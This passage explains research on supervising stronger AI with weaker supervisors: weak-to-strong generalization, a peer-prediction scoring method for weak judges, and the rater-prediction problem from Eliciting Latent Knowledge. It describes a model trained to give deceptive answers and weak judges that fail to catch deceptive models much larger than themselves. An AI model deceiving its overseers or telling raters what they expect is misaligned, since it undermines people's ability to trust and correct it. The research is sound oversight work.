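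In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the non-experts with a weak model. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels and measured

gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered up to about 80% of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, with a training method that let it confidently disagree with its supervisor. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to value learning, students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about 10%.

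Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. GPT-4 had already read large amounts of human writing about these tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out knowledge it had already learned from people. Human errors may also be easier for a very capable system to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

Delta learning, a later attempt at the same problem, uses pairs of answers as data instead of single answers. Another attempt changes how a weak judge scores the answers.

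### Peer prediction with weak judges

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, don't ask the judge which answer is right. They ask how much one model's answer helps the judge predict another's:

score = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

Suppose a small judge assigns model B's answer a probability of 5%, and raises it to 20% when it is also given model A's answer. Model A's score is ln(20/5) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The method averages these scores over all pairs of models.

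The idea is that a more knowledgeable model can predict a less knowledgeable one's answers better than the reverse. A student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but a student who made a mistake can't work out the correct solution. The method therefore measures differences in skill. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs about how answers relate, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie.

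Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. With a judge of 0.135 billion parameters, this restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to grade the answers directly. The method also became better at detecting deception as the size gap between judge and participants widened, while direct grading was worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can't solve the problem alone, so its predictions depend more on whether the answer it reads is honest.

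The results on correctness are less impressive. The correlation between scores and whether an answer was right was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter judge and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Such correlations tend to be low when one of the measures is binary. The method worked well in mathematics and biology, but its scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it also rewarded deception when at least half of the models were deceptive, though a much smaller judge did better.

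The theorem is about whether models answer honestly, not whether their answers are true. If every model believes that antibiotics cure colds, saying so is honest, and it helps the judge predict what the other models will say.

### Predicting the rater or tracking the truth

The main objection to all these methods is that a system that learns from raters may learn what a rater would say instead of what is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes this problem. A system that predicts the raters and a system that reports the truth give the same answers wherever the raters are right, so training on those questions can't favour either. Where the raters are wrong, their labels favour the system that predicts them.

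Raters of unequal skill help because they are wrong on different questions. Suppose a medical student labels the training data and a senior doctor marks the test. The table shows how three possible systems would answer.

| Questions | System that predicts the student | System that predicts the senior doctor | System that tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people are right | Right | Right | Right |
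| Only the student is wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Both make the same mistake | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The second row can show whether a system merely predicts the student. If a system trained on the student's labels gives the senior doctor's answer on questions where the two differ, it has learned something other than the student's opinions. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments both rely on such questions.

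However, this row can't separate the last two systems, because a chatbot that has read medical textbooks could predict senior doctors very well without tracking the truth. The third row would separate them, but the senior doctor would mark the truthful answer wrong.

A developer can still test the pattern one step at a time, by training a system on students' labels and checking it against junior doctors, then training it on junior doctors' labels and checking it against senior doctors. A system that surpasses its teachers at both steps is more likely to surpass the senior doctors when trained on their labels. But that inference fails if the system succeeded by recognising better-informed people, because there is nobody better informed than the senior doctors for it to recognise.

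A developer could also test a system against later evidence, by training it only on what doctors believed before a clinical trial and then checking whether it predicts the trial's result or repeats the doctors' mistaken expectations. The training data must not include the result. This test wouldn't work for questions about values, because no trial can settle them.
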